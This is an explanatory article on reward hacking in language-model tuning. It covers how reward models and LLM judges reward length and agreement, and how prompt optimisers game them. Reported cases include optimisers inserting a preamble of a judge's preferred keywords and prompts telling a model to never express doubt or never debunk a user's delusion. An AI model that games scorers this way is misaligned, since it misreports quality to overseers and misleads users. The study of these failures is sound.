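# When a language model is tuned to one evaluation: longer and more agreeable answers that score well without being better

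## How a score can rise while the answers do not improve

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, which is the question and instructions a person gives it. Developers rarely know in advance whether a change to the model, or to the standing instructions they place before every question, will improve its answers, so they test each change. They have the current version answer a fixed collection of prompts, called the evaluation set, and a scorer gives each answer a number. Then they change something and score the new version on the same prompts. If the average score rises, they keep the change; otherwise, they return to the previous version. They start the next trial from the version they kept.

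Developers cannot directly measure target quality, which is whether the answers are correct, clear and useful to the people who will read them, so they use a score as a proxy. The two usually rise together at first, but after enough rounds of tuning the score can keep rising while target quality stalls or falls. This is called drift, and in language models it tends to show up as answers that are longer, more heavily formatted and more agreeable. Detecting drift requires an outside check, a measure of quality that played no part in the optimisation, such as a different judge or a panel of expert readers.

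### Who runs the loop

Prompt writers revise instructions and keep the ones that score well, either by hand or with a second language model. Training algorithms repeat this cycle of revising and scoring much faster. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the scorer marks them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable. This can continue for thousands of steps without anyone reading the answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model before this training is called the base model.

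A training run produces several saved versions of a model, and a company that uses scores to choose which one to release adds another round of selection. Nathan Lambert says in the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that the team behind the open model Olmo 3 passed over versions that did best on chat tests marked by a language model, and instead released one with higher marks in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

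### Scorers, preference data and RLHF

A program can check the answer to a sum or run code against tests. Developers rely on people's preferences for questions that no program can check, such as whether an explanation of a tax rule is good. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Paid raters do much the same inside companies. The records of these choices are called preference data, and each one contains a prompt, two answers, and the rater's choice.

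People are too slow and expensive to mark every answer in a training run, so developers use preference data to train a reward model, which predicts the choices people would make. It gives each answer a single number. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the gap between two numbers to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other: equal numbers mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means that the higher answer wins about 73% of the time. Training a policy to score well on such a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

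average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the base model's. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gave the answer and the probability the base model would have given it. The constant β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the base model to increase its reward, but it does not correct the reward model's preferences.

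A language model can also score the answers itself, in which case it is called a judge. Developers may ask the judge for an overall verdict or give it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and have it mark each criterion as met or not met. Judges are cheap and fast. Wang and colleagues point out that the training signal then reflects the judge's own blind spots and habits of language, whereas a reward model's signal would reflect those of the human raters.

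Each of these scorers will be wrong about some answers, but many of the errors do no harm. If a scorer gave every answer ten points too many, the developer would still make the right choice. Errors matter when they put answers in the wrong order, which is how Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward. These errors can also enter at more than one stage. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the reward model imitates raters, who stand in for the eventual readers.

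### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than language models and is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy in the 1970s. Central banks then relied on equations that predicted how much money people would hold, given incomes and interest rates. Between 1972 and 1974 these equations failed in most developed countries. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, he wrote that a statistical pattern that has held in the past tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The version most people now know, that a measure no longer measures well once people make it their target,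 comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), who took up a phrase of Keith Hoskin's in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities.

Neither version explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and answer length can illustrate each one.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. Selecting for an imperfect measure selects for the measure's error as well as for the goal. Suppose that answers vary in length for no particular reason, and that the scorer gives some credit for length. The top-scoring answer will then usually be a good answer that also happens to be long, and its score will overstate its quality. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect "cannot be avoided", since every inexact measure has it. It is also fairly benign. *Scaling Laws for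 Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the case in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise, with quality and noise both normally distributed. The gain in score then divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances, so quality keeps rising, though by less than the score.

Extremal Goodhart concerns answers far outside the range covered by the training data. For example, if the answers in the preference data ran from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones were nearly always better, a reward model fitted to those data may score a 2,000-word answer even higher, though no rater ever saw one. The benefit of length may already have been levelling off in the data while the reward model learned a straight line. Or the relationship between length and quality may change at some point, for instance because readers give up after the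 first screen. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate subtypes, an inadequate model and a change of regime. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments they saw optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable. They expect extremal effects to account for most of the drop in quality they measured under heavy optimisation.

In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Being well informed tends to make an answer both longer and better, but an instruction to write at least 500 words will make answers longer without making them better informed. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions, such as that instruction, and treat selection among existing answers separately. Gao and colleagues use it more loosely, to include selection. The difference has some practical importance because the longest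 of several answers written without a length instruction may still be a well-informed one.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a company that wants a high place in a public ranking, and knows that voters favour long answers, can enter a version of its model built to write them. Gao and colleagues also apply the term to a model that actively manipulates its scorer, though in 2022 they thought their own models were too weak to do this. By 2026, Wang and colleagues had listed manipulating the judge as a typical pattern of reward hacking, which means gaining reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Most padding can be explained without an adversary, because an algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more probable will lengthen answers whenever long ones score higher, even if nothing in the model represents the scorer.

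### Fitting the questions and exploiting the scoring rule

A score can mislead its owner in two quite different ways, and the remedy for one is useless against the other.

One way a score can rise without better answers is overfitting, which here means fitting the particular questions. Somebody who edits a prompt fifty times against the same hundred questions will end up keeping some edits that help only with those questions, such as a reminder about a unit conversion that three of them need. The usual remedy, as elsewhere in statistics, is to hold back some questions and score the final version on them. If the gain came from fitting the old questions, much of it will disappear on the new ones.

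A score can also rise because the model exploits the scoring rule. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting because the model really does get better at the proxy objective, which is not the true goal. A judge that favours long answers also favours them on questions the developer kept back, so the gain persists on fresh questions and the developer may take this as proof that the improvement is real. Lambert's lecture makes the point explicitly for reward models, whose scores keep improving on the validation set, the data reserved for checking.

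Both can be present at once, and simple bookkeeping separates them:

score on the evaluation set − target quality = (score on the evaluation set − score on fresh questions) + (score on fresh questions − target quality)

Suppose a judge's score for a prompt rises from 70 to 80 out of 100 over many rounds of editing. On fresh questions, the same judge gives the prompt 77, while expert readers using the same scale give it 70. All three measures started at 70. Three of the ten points therefore came from fitting the prompt to the original questions, and the other seven came from exploiting the judge. A developer with fresh questions but no expert readers would detect only the first problem and report the remaining seven points as a real improvement.

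Gao and colleagues remark that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. That is correct, and it explains why people so often confuse the two. The distinction still matters because the two problems need different remedies. Using more questions, or newer ones, shrinks the first bracket in the equation, but only changing the scorer can reduce the second.

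Imitating the raters more accurately may not be enough either, because raters make mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The raters had approved of what looked like a grasp, so a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have scored it highly too.

### Picking the best of sixteen answers

A small calculation shows how the same scorer can be useful at one stage of development and harmful at another. Let each answer have a quality Q and a length L, both measured from their averages and both normally distributed, and let them be independent, so that longer answers are no better and no worse on the whole. The scorer computes

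S = Q + 0.5L.

The model writes 16 answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score S. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. We still need to work out how much of that increase comes from better quality.

Suppose first that Q and L both have a standard deviation of 1. S then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12, and the chosen answer scores 1.97 above the average. As in Gao and colleagues' formula, this rise divides between quality and length in proportion to the variance each contributes. Quality contributes 1 of the 1.25, or 80%, so Q rises by 1.58. The length term contributes the remaining 0.39, so L rises by 0.79, and the developer gets answers that are much better and somewhat longer.

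Now suppose the model is already close to the best it can do on these questions. Its answers hardly differ in quality, so Q has a standard deviation of only 0.2, while length varies as much as before. The variance of S falls to 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The best of 16 still scores 0.95 above the average, but only 14% of that difference now comes from quality.

| Average change from keeping the best of 16 | Quality varies widely (standard deviation 1) | Quality near its ceiling (standard deviation 0.2) |
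|---|---|---|
| Score S | +1.97 | +0.95 |
| Quality Q | +1.58 | +0.13 |
| Length L | +0.79 | +1.64 |
| Share of the score's rise that is length | 20% | 86% |
| Value to readers, if they value Q − 0.2L | +1.42 | −0.20 |

The last row also assumes that readers mildly dislike extra length for its own sake. This dislike makes little difference when quality varies widely. Near the ceiling, it outweighs the small gain in quality, so the selected answers are worse for the reader than an answer picked at random. This happens when the standard deviation of Q falls below about 0.32. Below that point, choosing from more answers increases the readers' loss, which grows from 0.20 to 0.23 with 32 answers to choose from.

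Both columns use the same scoring rule and differ only in how much real improvement is available. Successful tuning tends to reduce that amount, since each round uses up some of the improvements that were easy to find, but the developer sees the score go up every time. The 16 candidates could also be 16 versions of a prompt, each with its average score over the evaluation set. A version that won because its answers were longer would then keep most of its lead on new questions.

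Gao and colleagues conclude that quality keeps rising with the score, but they assume that the error in the score is independent of what readers value. In the example, the error is length, which the scorer rewards and the readers dislike, so their result does not contradict the table.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure that equals the goal plus an error. They find only a very weak form of the law when the error is normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so huge errors are more common than huge successes, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A scorer that is occasionally badly wrong may therefore be a worse guide to the very best answers than one that is always slightly wrong.

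### Why length and agreement

The same arithmetic applies if L is any other trait that the scorer credits and readers do not want. Two such traits recur, verbosity and sycophancy. Verbosity is length beyond what the answer needs, such as repetition, unrequested background or headings over two-line paragraphs. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what the facts support. Wang and colleagues separate a surface kind of sycophancy, stock phrases such as "you're right that", from a deeper kind in which the answer argues for the user's belief and leaves out the evidence against it. The deeper kind is harder to remove because it may contain no stock phrase to penalize.

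A score can rise without better answers partly because a model may lack the knowledge or reasoning ability to answer a hard question correctly, whereas almost any model can add a paragraph or endorse the user's plan. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason optimisation moves toward surface features. Lambert has a similar intuition, that reinforcement learning will improve whichever objective is easiest to improve.

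A model can also give a longer or more agreeable answer to nearly every prompt. Correcting a fact about kidney function improves only the few answers that involve kidneys, while a habit of writing longer answers changes every answer in the evaluation set. Even a small bonus for length on each answer can therefore move the average more than a real improvement on a handful of questions. Agreement applies to slightly fewer prompts, since some contain no opinion to agree with, but most leave room for a compliment.

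Scorers reward length and agreement because both partly track quality. A thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one, and users are often right, so the correct answer often agrees with them. Wang and colleagues describe how raters who cannot easily check a complex answer take its length as a sign of thoroughness. Raters may also prefer answers that affirm what they already think. The reward model learns both associations from their choices. It has to reduce many qualities to one number, and Wang and colleagues argue that a simple regularity such as length survives this reduction better than a subtle one such as concision, which depends on what the question required.

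The same correlation means that a longer answer can be a better one. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, an answer that also gives the dose at which they become unsafe is more useful. Lambert compares three open models before and after training on preference data, using 16 shared prompts. The earlier versions tended to answer in one block of prose. The later ones kept the same facts but put the definition first and arranged the rest under headings and in numbered lists, which Lambert finds easier to read and use. For one of those models, Tülu 3, the preference stage made the answers chattier and also improved mathematics, coding and instruction following. Comparing word counts before and after that stage would not have measured those improvements.

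## Rewriting a prompt again and again to please one judge

In prompt optimisation, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions. This is the easiest kind of tuning to inspect, because anyone can read the final prompt and see what the rewriting added. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes running this process in production for several months, mostly for reviewing commercial contracts, and lists eleven ways in which the scores were misleading.

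### The loop and its rule for keeping a change

Wahi's ten evaluation suites contain between 9 and 100 cases each. Two consist of commercial contracts, with 100 and 47 cases, and one consists of 54 directories of source code to grade. The other seven have at most 19 cases each and test whether the model can check contract clauses against policy. The model has to say whether a clause breaks the rules, quote the offending words and explain the problem. Human contract reviewers provided reference answers for the first two parts. The explanation has no single correct wording, so a judge decides whether it means the same as the reviewer's.

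The loop divides the work among several models. A critic reads the failing cases and diagnoses the cause, an optimiser drafts a small edit to the prompt, and a third model, called the teacher, approves or rejects the draft. A coordinating agent runs the evaluations and applies the edits. Before the teacher sees a draft, fixed checks reject it if it adds more than one worked example, for instance, or breaks the output format. The coordinator applies an edit that passes both stages, reruns the training cases, and keeps the edit if

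pass rate with the edit ≥ pass rate without it.

Over about fifty iterations, the automatic checks rejected 13 changes. The teacher had approved six of them, but they lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. The checks catch edits that lower the score, but they cannot catch an edit that raises it for a bad reason.

### A preamble made of the judge's favourite words

The judge that graded explanations relied too much on particular phrases. In one case, the model and the human reviewer both flagged a clause that set a revenue target. The model's reason was that a contractor cannot deliver revenue, and the reviewer's was that the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the model because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

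The optimiser exploited this weakness by rewriting the prompt so that the model began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi gives no word counts, but a person reading these reviews would have had to get past the same stock terms each time to reach the same findings as before. Nothing in the history of edits had pointed the optimiser toward the judge's keywords. According to Wahi, it copied the vocabulary because that was an easier way to gain marks than finding defects more precisely.

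The size of the jump from 23.1% to 80.0% is less certain than it looks, because Wahi does not name the suite or give the number of cases. Only the compliance suites score explanations separately. In a suite of that size, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13 explanations, while 80.0% is possible only with 5, 10 or 15. If both figures come from one suite, the number of explanations scored must have changed between the two measurements.

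Biddulph and Carroll (2026) measured the damage more clearly in a controlled experiment. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, they gave a prompt optimiser scoring rules with known flaws and also computed the intended score. In one task, the model links two words through common phrases, then has to list every reason its links might be invalid. The judge reads the whole answer, so admitting a weakness can lower the score. The best-scoring prompt instructed the model to call each link valid and never express doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.63 by the flawed rule and 0.24 by the intended one.

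In another of their tasks, simulated users ask about a delusional belief, and the flawed rule rewards the model for agreeing with those who trust AI uncritically. The best-scoring prompt told the model to open its replies to these users with words such as "Absolutely" and never to debunk the belief. It scored 0.83 by the flawed rule and 0.46 by the intended one.

Because tricks like these appear in the prompt in plain English, a person can delete them. Biddulph and Carroll told a language model which trick to look for and had it delete the trick from the prompt. The intended score rose and the flawed score fell, so a developer who keeps whichever prompt gets the higher flawed score would put the deleted lines back. We can't tell much from the experiment about how often such tricks arise by themselves, because most of the runs explicitly asked the optimiser to look for exploits. The runs did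 this because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them.

### Revising the judge

Wahi also tried to improve the judge, using the code suite, where the judge grades each directory from 1 to 5 and human grades exist for comparison. An early prototype of this loop replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned no grades, so the software recorded a 3 for every directory. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human grades than the judge's usual 4s and 5s. The loop selected this prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

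A later campaign went through six versions of the judge's prompt.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum grades for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
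| 5 | Maximum grades for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the grade | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Only the last change helped. A language model writes its output in order, so a judge that gives the grade first will then write reasons to fit it. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore the rubric's wording but not the order in which it must write its output. That may be right, but the evidence is a gain of five directories over round 5 and three over the original rubric. Each round ran once, and the best of six equally good prompts will usually beat the first by luck. Wahi also did not test whether the revised judge could resist a preamble like the one in the compliance suite.

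The same judge shows how badly a small tuning set can mislead. Wahi had tuned it on 15 directories until it matched the reference grades on 80% of them, but it matched on only 51.9% of all 54. It matched on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Most of this gap looks like ordinary overfitting. Some of it may come from the reference grades, because senior engineers graded only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to imitate them graded the other 39.

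### What a frozen holdout can detect

To guard against overfitting, Wahi's coordinator sets some cases aside before the first edit and never changes the split. The models that propose edits see only the training cases. After each iteration, the coordinator reads only the pass rate from the held-out cases, and warns if the training pass rate has risen while the held-out rate has not.

In the largest suite, with 81 training cases and 19 held out, one optimisation run raised the training pass rate by 11.1 points (nine more passes) and the held-out pass rate by 10.5 points (two more passes). Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim of generalisation. However, rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case, and one fewer held-out pass would have reduced that gain to 5.3 points. The result makes pure memorisation less likely, but it does not show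 how much of the gain carries over to new contracts.

Even a holdout of thousands of cases would have missed the vocabulary trick if the same judge had marked them. The preamble goes into every explanation, so both pass rates would have risen together and the warning would not have triggered. Fresh questions don't help with a judge that favours long answers either. Wahi (2026) notes in the follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, that a second judge could expose a shortcut peculiar to the first. The separate measure of precision in finding defects revealed the preamble.

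A language model also judged the answers on the 19 held-out contracts, deciding whether each met a written requirement, so some of the 10.5-point gain there could come from pleasing that judge.

Wahi's other holdouts had only four to eight cases. Suites with fewer than 20 cases had no holdout, so by that rule none of the compliance suites had one. In a four-case holdout, each case is worth 25 points. A prompt that would pass 70% of all such cases has a 24% chance of passing all four and a 35% chance of passing two or fewer. A holdout this small can reveal a collapse in performance, but it can't show whether an edit was useful.

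The report has other limits, most of which Wahi acknowledges. It has a single author, every pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one proprietary family. The systems are internal, so nobody else can rerun them. Some details are also inconsistent. The 15 directories used for tuning become 10 cases in a later passage, and an appendix caps holdouts at eight cases although the largest suite had 19. Wahi recorded the failures it describes while pursuing other goals, so the report shows that they can happen in real use but not how common they are.

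### Changing the judge: Swiss law examinations

A larger study, *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested directly whether a prompt written to score well with one judge also scores well with another. It used LEXam, a benchmark of questions from Swiss university law examinations. The researchers optimised prompts on 300 open questions and kept another 2,541 for the final test. Two language models were the judges, Qwen3-32B and the stricter DeepSeek-V3.

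Their optimisation method, ProTeGi, revises a prompt over six rounds. In each round, the model answers 60 questions with a candidate prompt, and the optimiser finds the questions on which it scored lower than with LEXam's original prompt. The optimiser writes a criticism of what went wrong and edits the prompt accordingly. The judge then scores the candidates on 240 other questions, and the best one goes into the next round. Elganayni and colleagues did this for four models under each judge, then had the other judge score the results. The table gives the gains over LEXam's original prompt on the test questions, in points out of 100.

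| Model answering | Tuned to lenient judge, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient judge, scored by strict | Tuned to strict judge, scored by strict | Tuned to strict judge, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

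All eight transfers produced a gain, so the improvement did not come only from fitting one judge's habits. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge transferred better in every case. For three of the four models, the strict judge even scored them higher than the prompts tuned to it.

Elganayni and colleagues explain this by the kind of criticism each judge produced. The strict judge criticised answers for including things they should not have, and the optimiser added prohibitions and narrow rules, such as how to treat the taxation of general partnerships. The lenient judge criticised omissions more, which led to general advice on structuring a legal analysis. The explanation is plausible, but each combination of model and judge had only one optimisation run, and the strict judge gave every model lower marks at the start, which left more room for improvement.

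Whether the answers became legally better is less clear. The researchers read the answers to the ten questions with the largest score gains and found the new ones more detailed, and legally plausible where the old ones had been weak. In one case, the original prompt had restricted the choice of applicable law so tightly that the model could not reach the correct answer. All the improved answers they read were also longer, and the judges did not mark them down even when their comments mentioned verbosity. Because these ten questions were chosen for their large gains, they cannot represent the other 2,531. If both judges reward length, a prompt that raises scores from one by producing longer answers will also raise scores from the other. Having lawyers mark a random sample, without knowing which prompt produced each answer, would provide the missing outside check.

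The study also optimised prompts against a panel of judges, counting only the lowest mark. For the one model tested, the panel's score rose by just 0.79 points. When single judges scored the resulting prompt, it gained 0.99 points with the lenient judge and lost 0.78 with the strict one. The results could mean that the panel blocked shortcuts that worked on only one judge, or that its members' conflicting criticisms left the optimiser with nothing useful to follow.

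### Years of reuse with fixed answers

Machine learning researchers have long worried about using the same test too often. For years, thousands of papers compared image classifiers on the same collections of labelled photographs, chiefly ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and later designs built on whatever had scored well. In 2019 Recht and colleagues reported rebuilding both test sets by the original procedure and running the old models on the new versions. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) says that accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, and attributes most of the fall to small differences between the old and new photographs. The models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that overfitting should have hurt newer models most,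 because they had had more time to adapt to the old test.

Roelofs and colleagues found much the same in 2019 on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, while the organisers keep another part for the final ranking. The researchers saw little sign of severe overfitting across more than a hundred competitions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the public scores a remarkably good guide to the final ranking, even with thousands of teams.

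Fregonara and colleagues then broke the rule on purpose, training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and choosing the training settings either on separate validation data or on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.8 points on a small language task, the largest increase. Each task had the same best model under both methods, and the only changes in rank were two swaps between adjacent models too close to separate. However, they drew the settings at random, whereas a prompt optimiser uses earlier failures to decide what to try next.

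Dwork and colleagues (2015) had already designed a holdout that can survive such repeated, responsive use. The developer submits each new version to a program, and only the program can see the held-out questions. It compares the version's training score with its held-out score. If the two agree to within a small margin, it reports only the training score, which tells the developer almost nothing about the held-out questions. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out score with some random noise added. It also adds noise to the margin. No single held-out question can then have much influence on what the developer sees, so later versions cannot adapt closely to those questions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) credits such methods with supporting quadratically more queries in the worst case. Roughly, a test set that was safe for a thousand successive queries is now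 safe for a million. The method would do little for Wahi's suites, because noise large enough to hide one case among 19 would also hide most real improvements. It would not have stopped the preamble on a suite of any size, because it protects only the accuracy of the estimate of the judge's score.

A simpler explanation for why ordinary reuse did so little harm is that developers learn very little about the test questions from each trial if they react only when a version clearly beats the previous best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria, because a version can then be the best in many different ways. The number of test questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of versions tried when there is a single score, but with the square root when there are enough criteria.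 For 10,000 versions, ignoring constants, those are about 9 and 100.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked records from four language model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models and merging those that did well. When the benchmark reported results by task, the merged entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when it reported only a new top overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and they leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. The prompt optimisers in Wahi's loop and the LEXam study got even more detailed feedback because they could read the failing answers.

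The reassuring results all come from tests in which each question has a fixed answer. A classifier that labels photographs cannot raise its score by giving longer or more agreeable answers. Reusing the test can inflate the score only if the classifier is fitted to those particular questions, and on large tests that effect was small. When a judge gives higher scores on hundreds of fresh questions but readers see no improvement, the judge is therefore a more likely cause than the reuse of questions. With only 15 directories or 19 contracts, either explanation is possible.

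Fixed answers help only if they are right. In one of Wahi's compliance suites, a software fault had reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, so an agreement without its mandatory tax clauses counted as compliant. The model lost marks for correctly reporting the missing clauses. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, and the score went up.

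## Reward models that paid for length

Training against a reward model, unlike rewriting a prompt, doesn't produce a prompt that people can read afterwards. Researchers reported from 2020 onward that this training made answers longer, and between 2022 and 2024 they measured how much longer. The case is now historical, because most of the figures are for small models that nobody would release today, and newer reward models handle length differently.

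### A rise and then a fall

Having people judge every stage of training would have been too expensive for Gao, Schulman and Hilton, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a language model instead. This "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), determined which answers counted as better. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

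They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n selection, as in the earlier example with 16 answers, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n for n answers. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases the proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the base model's average score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold score:

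best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. In both, a larger a means a faster gain, and a larger b means the gain ends sooner.

The first curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the gain is gone. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

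| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from sixteen answers brings 90% of the possible gain, and choosing from 60,000 is hardly better than choosing from four. The last row corresponds to a real experiment. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000, and its prediction held.

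Larger proxies were safer to optimise against. In best-of-n selection, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and b fell as the proxy grew. If b fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in the example while a stayed at 1, the peak would rise from 1 to 1.25 and come at about 1,400 answers instead of 147. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same a for every proxy and vary only b. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

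A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

More preference data helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and tests it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A developer should therefore let the divergence grow only as fast as that logarithm. By this rough formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the achievable gain by about 9%.

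The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline.

Gao and colleagues give an example that shows how far a gold model's scores can be from a person's judgment. The prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, more than the sponge. Scores on single questions are noisy, but most people would still prefer the sponge. The researchers acknowledge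 that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model had favoured long answers, padding would have counted as an improvement.

### How much of the gain was length

The curves also don't show what changed in the answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair and was instructed to be unhelpful in one of them.

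To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, the researchers sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. A gain within a bin could not have come from moving to longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
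| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, using the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, using length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain disappeared, but that result is not very reliable because so few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. In a second run with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths stayed closer together and 15% of the gain remained. The most gain remained on Stack, possibly because its answers were already near the maximum length and could not get much longer.

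The last row of the table comes from a run without any reward model. The reward was

1 − |length/target − 1|,

with a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5 and one of 156 tokens earned 1, whatever they contained. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI's language models then compared the results with the untrained model's answers. Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward.

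These annotators responded to more than length, as another of the comparisons shows. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training had changed something besides length. Without the KL penalty, the same training produced longer answers that won less often. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model lengthened its answers with more descriptive writing instead.

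### Where the preference came from

The preference data were only slightly biased towards length, with the longer answer preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models trained on these data were much more biased. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, where 1 would mean that reward rose in a straight line with length.

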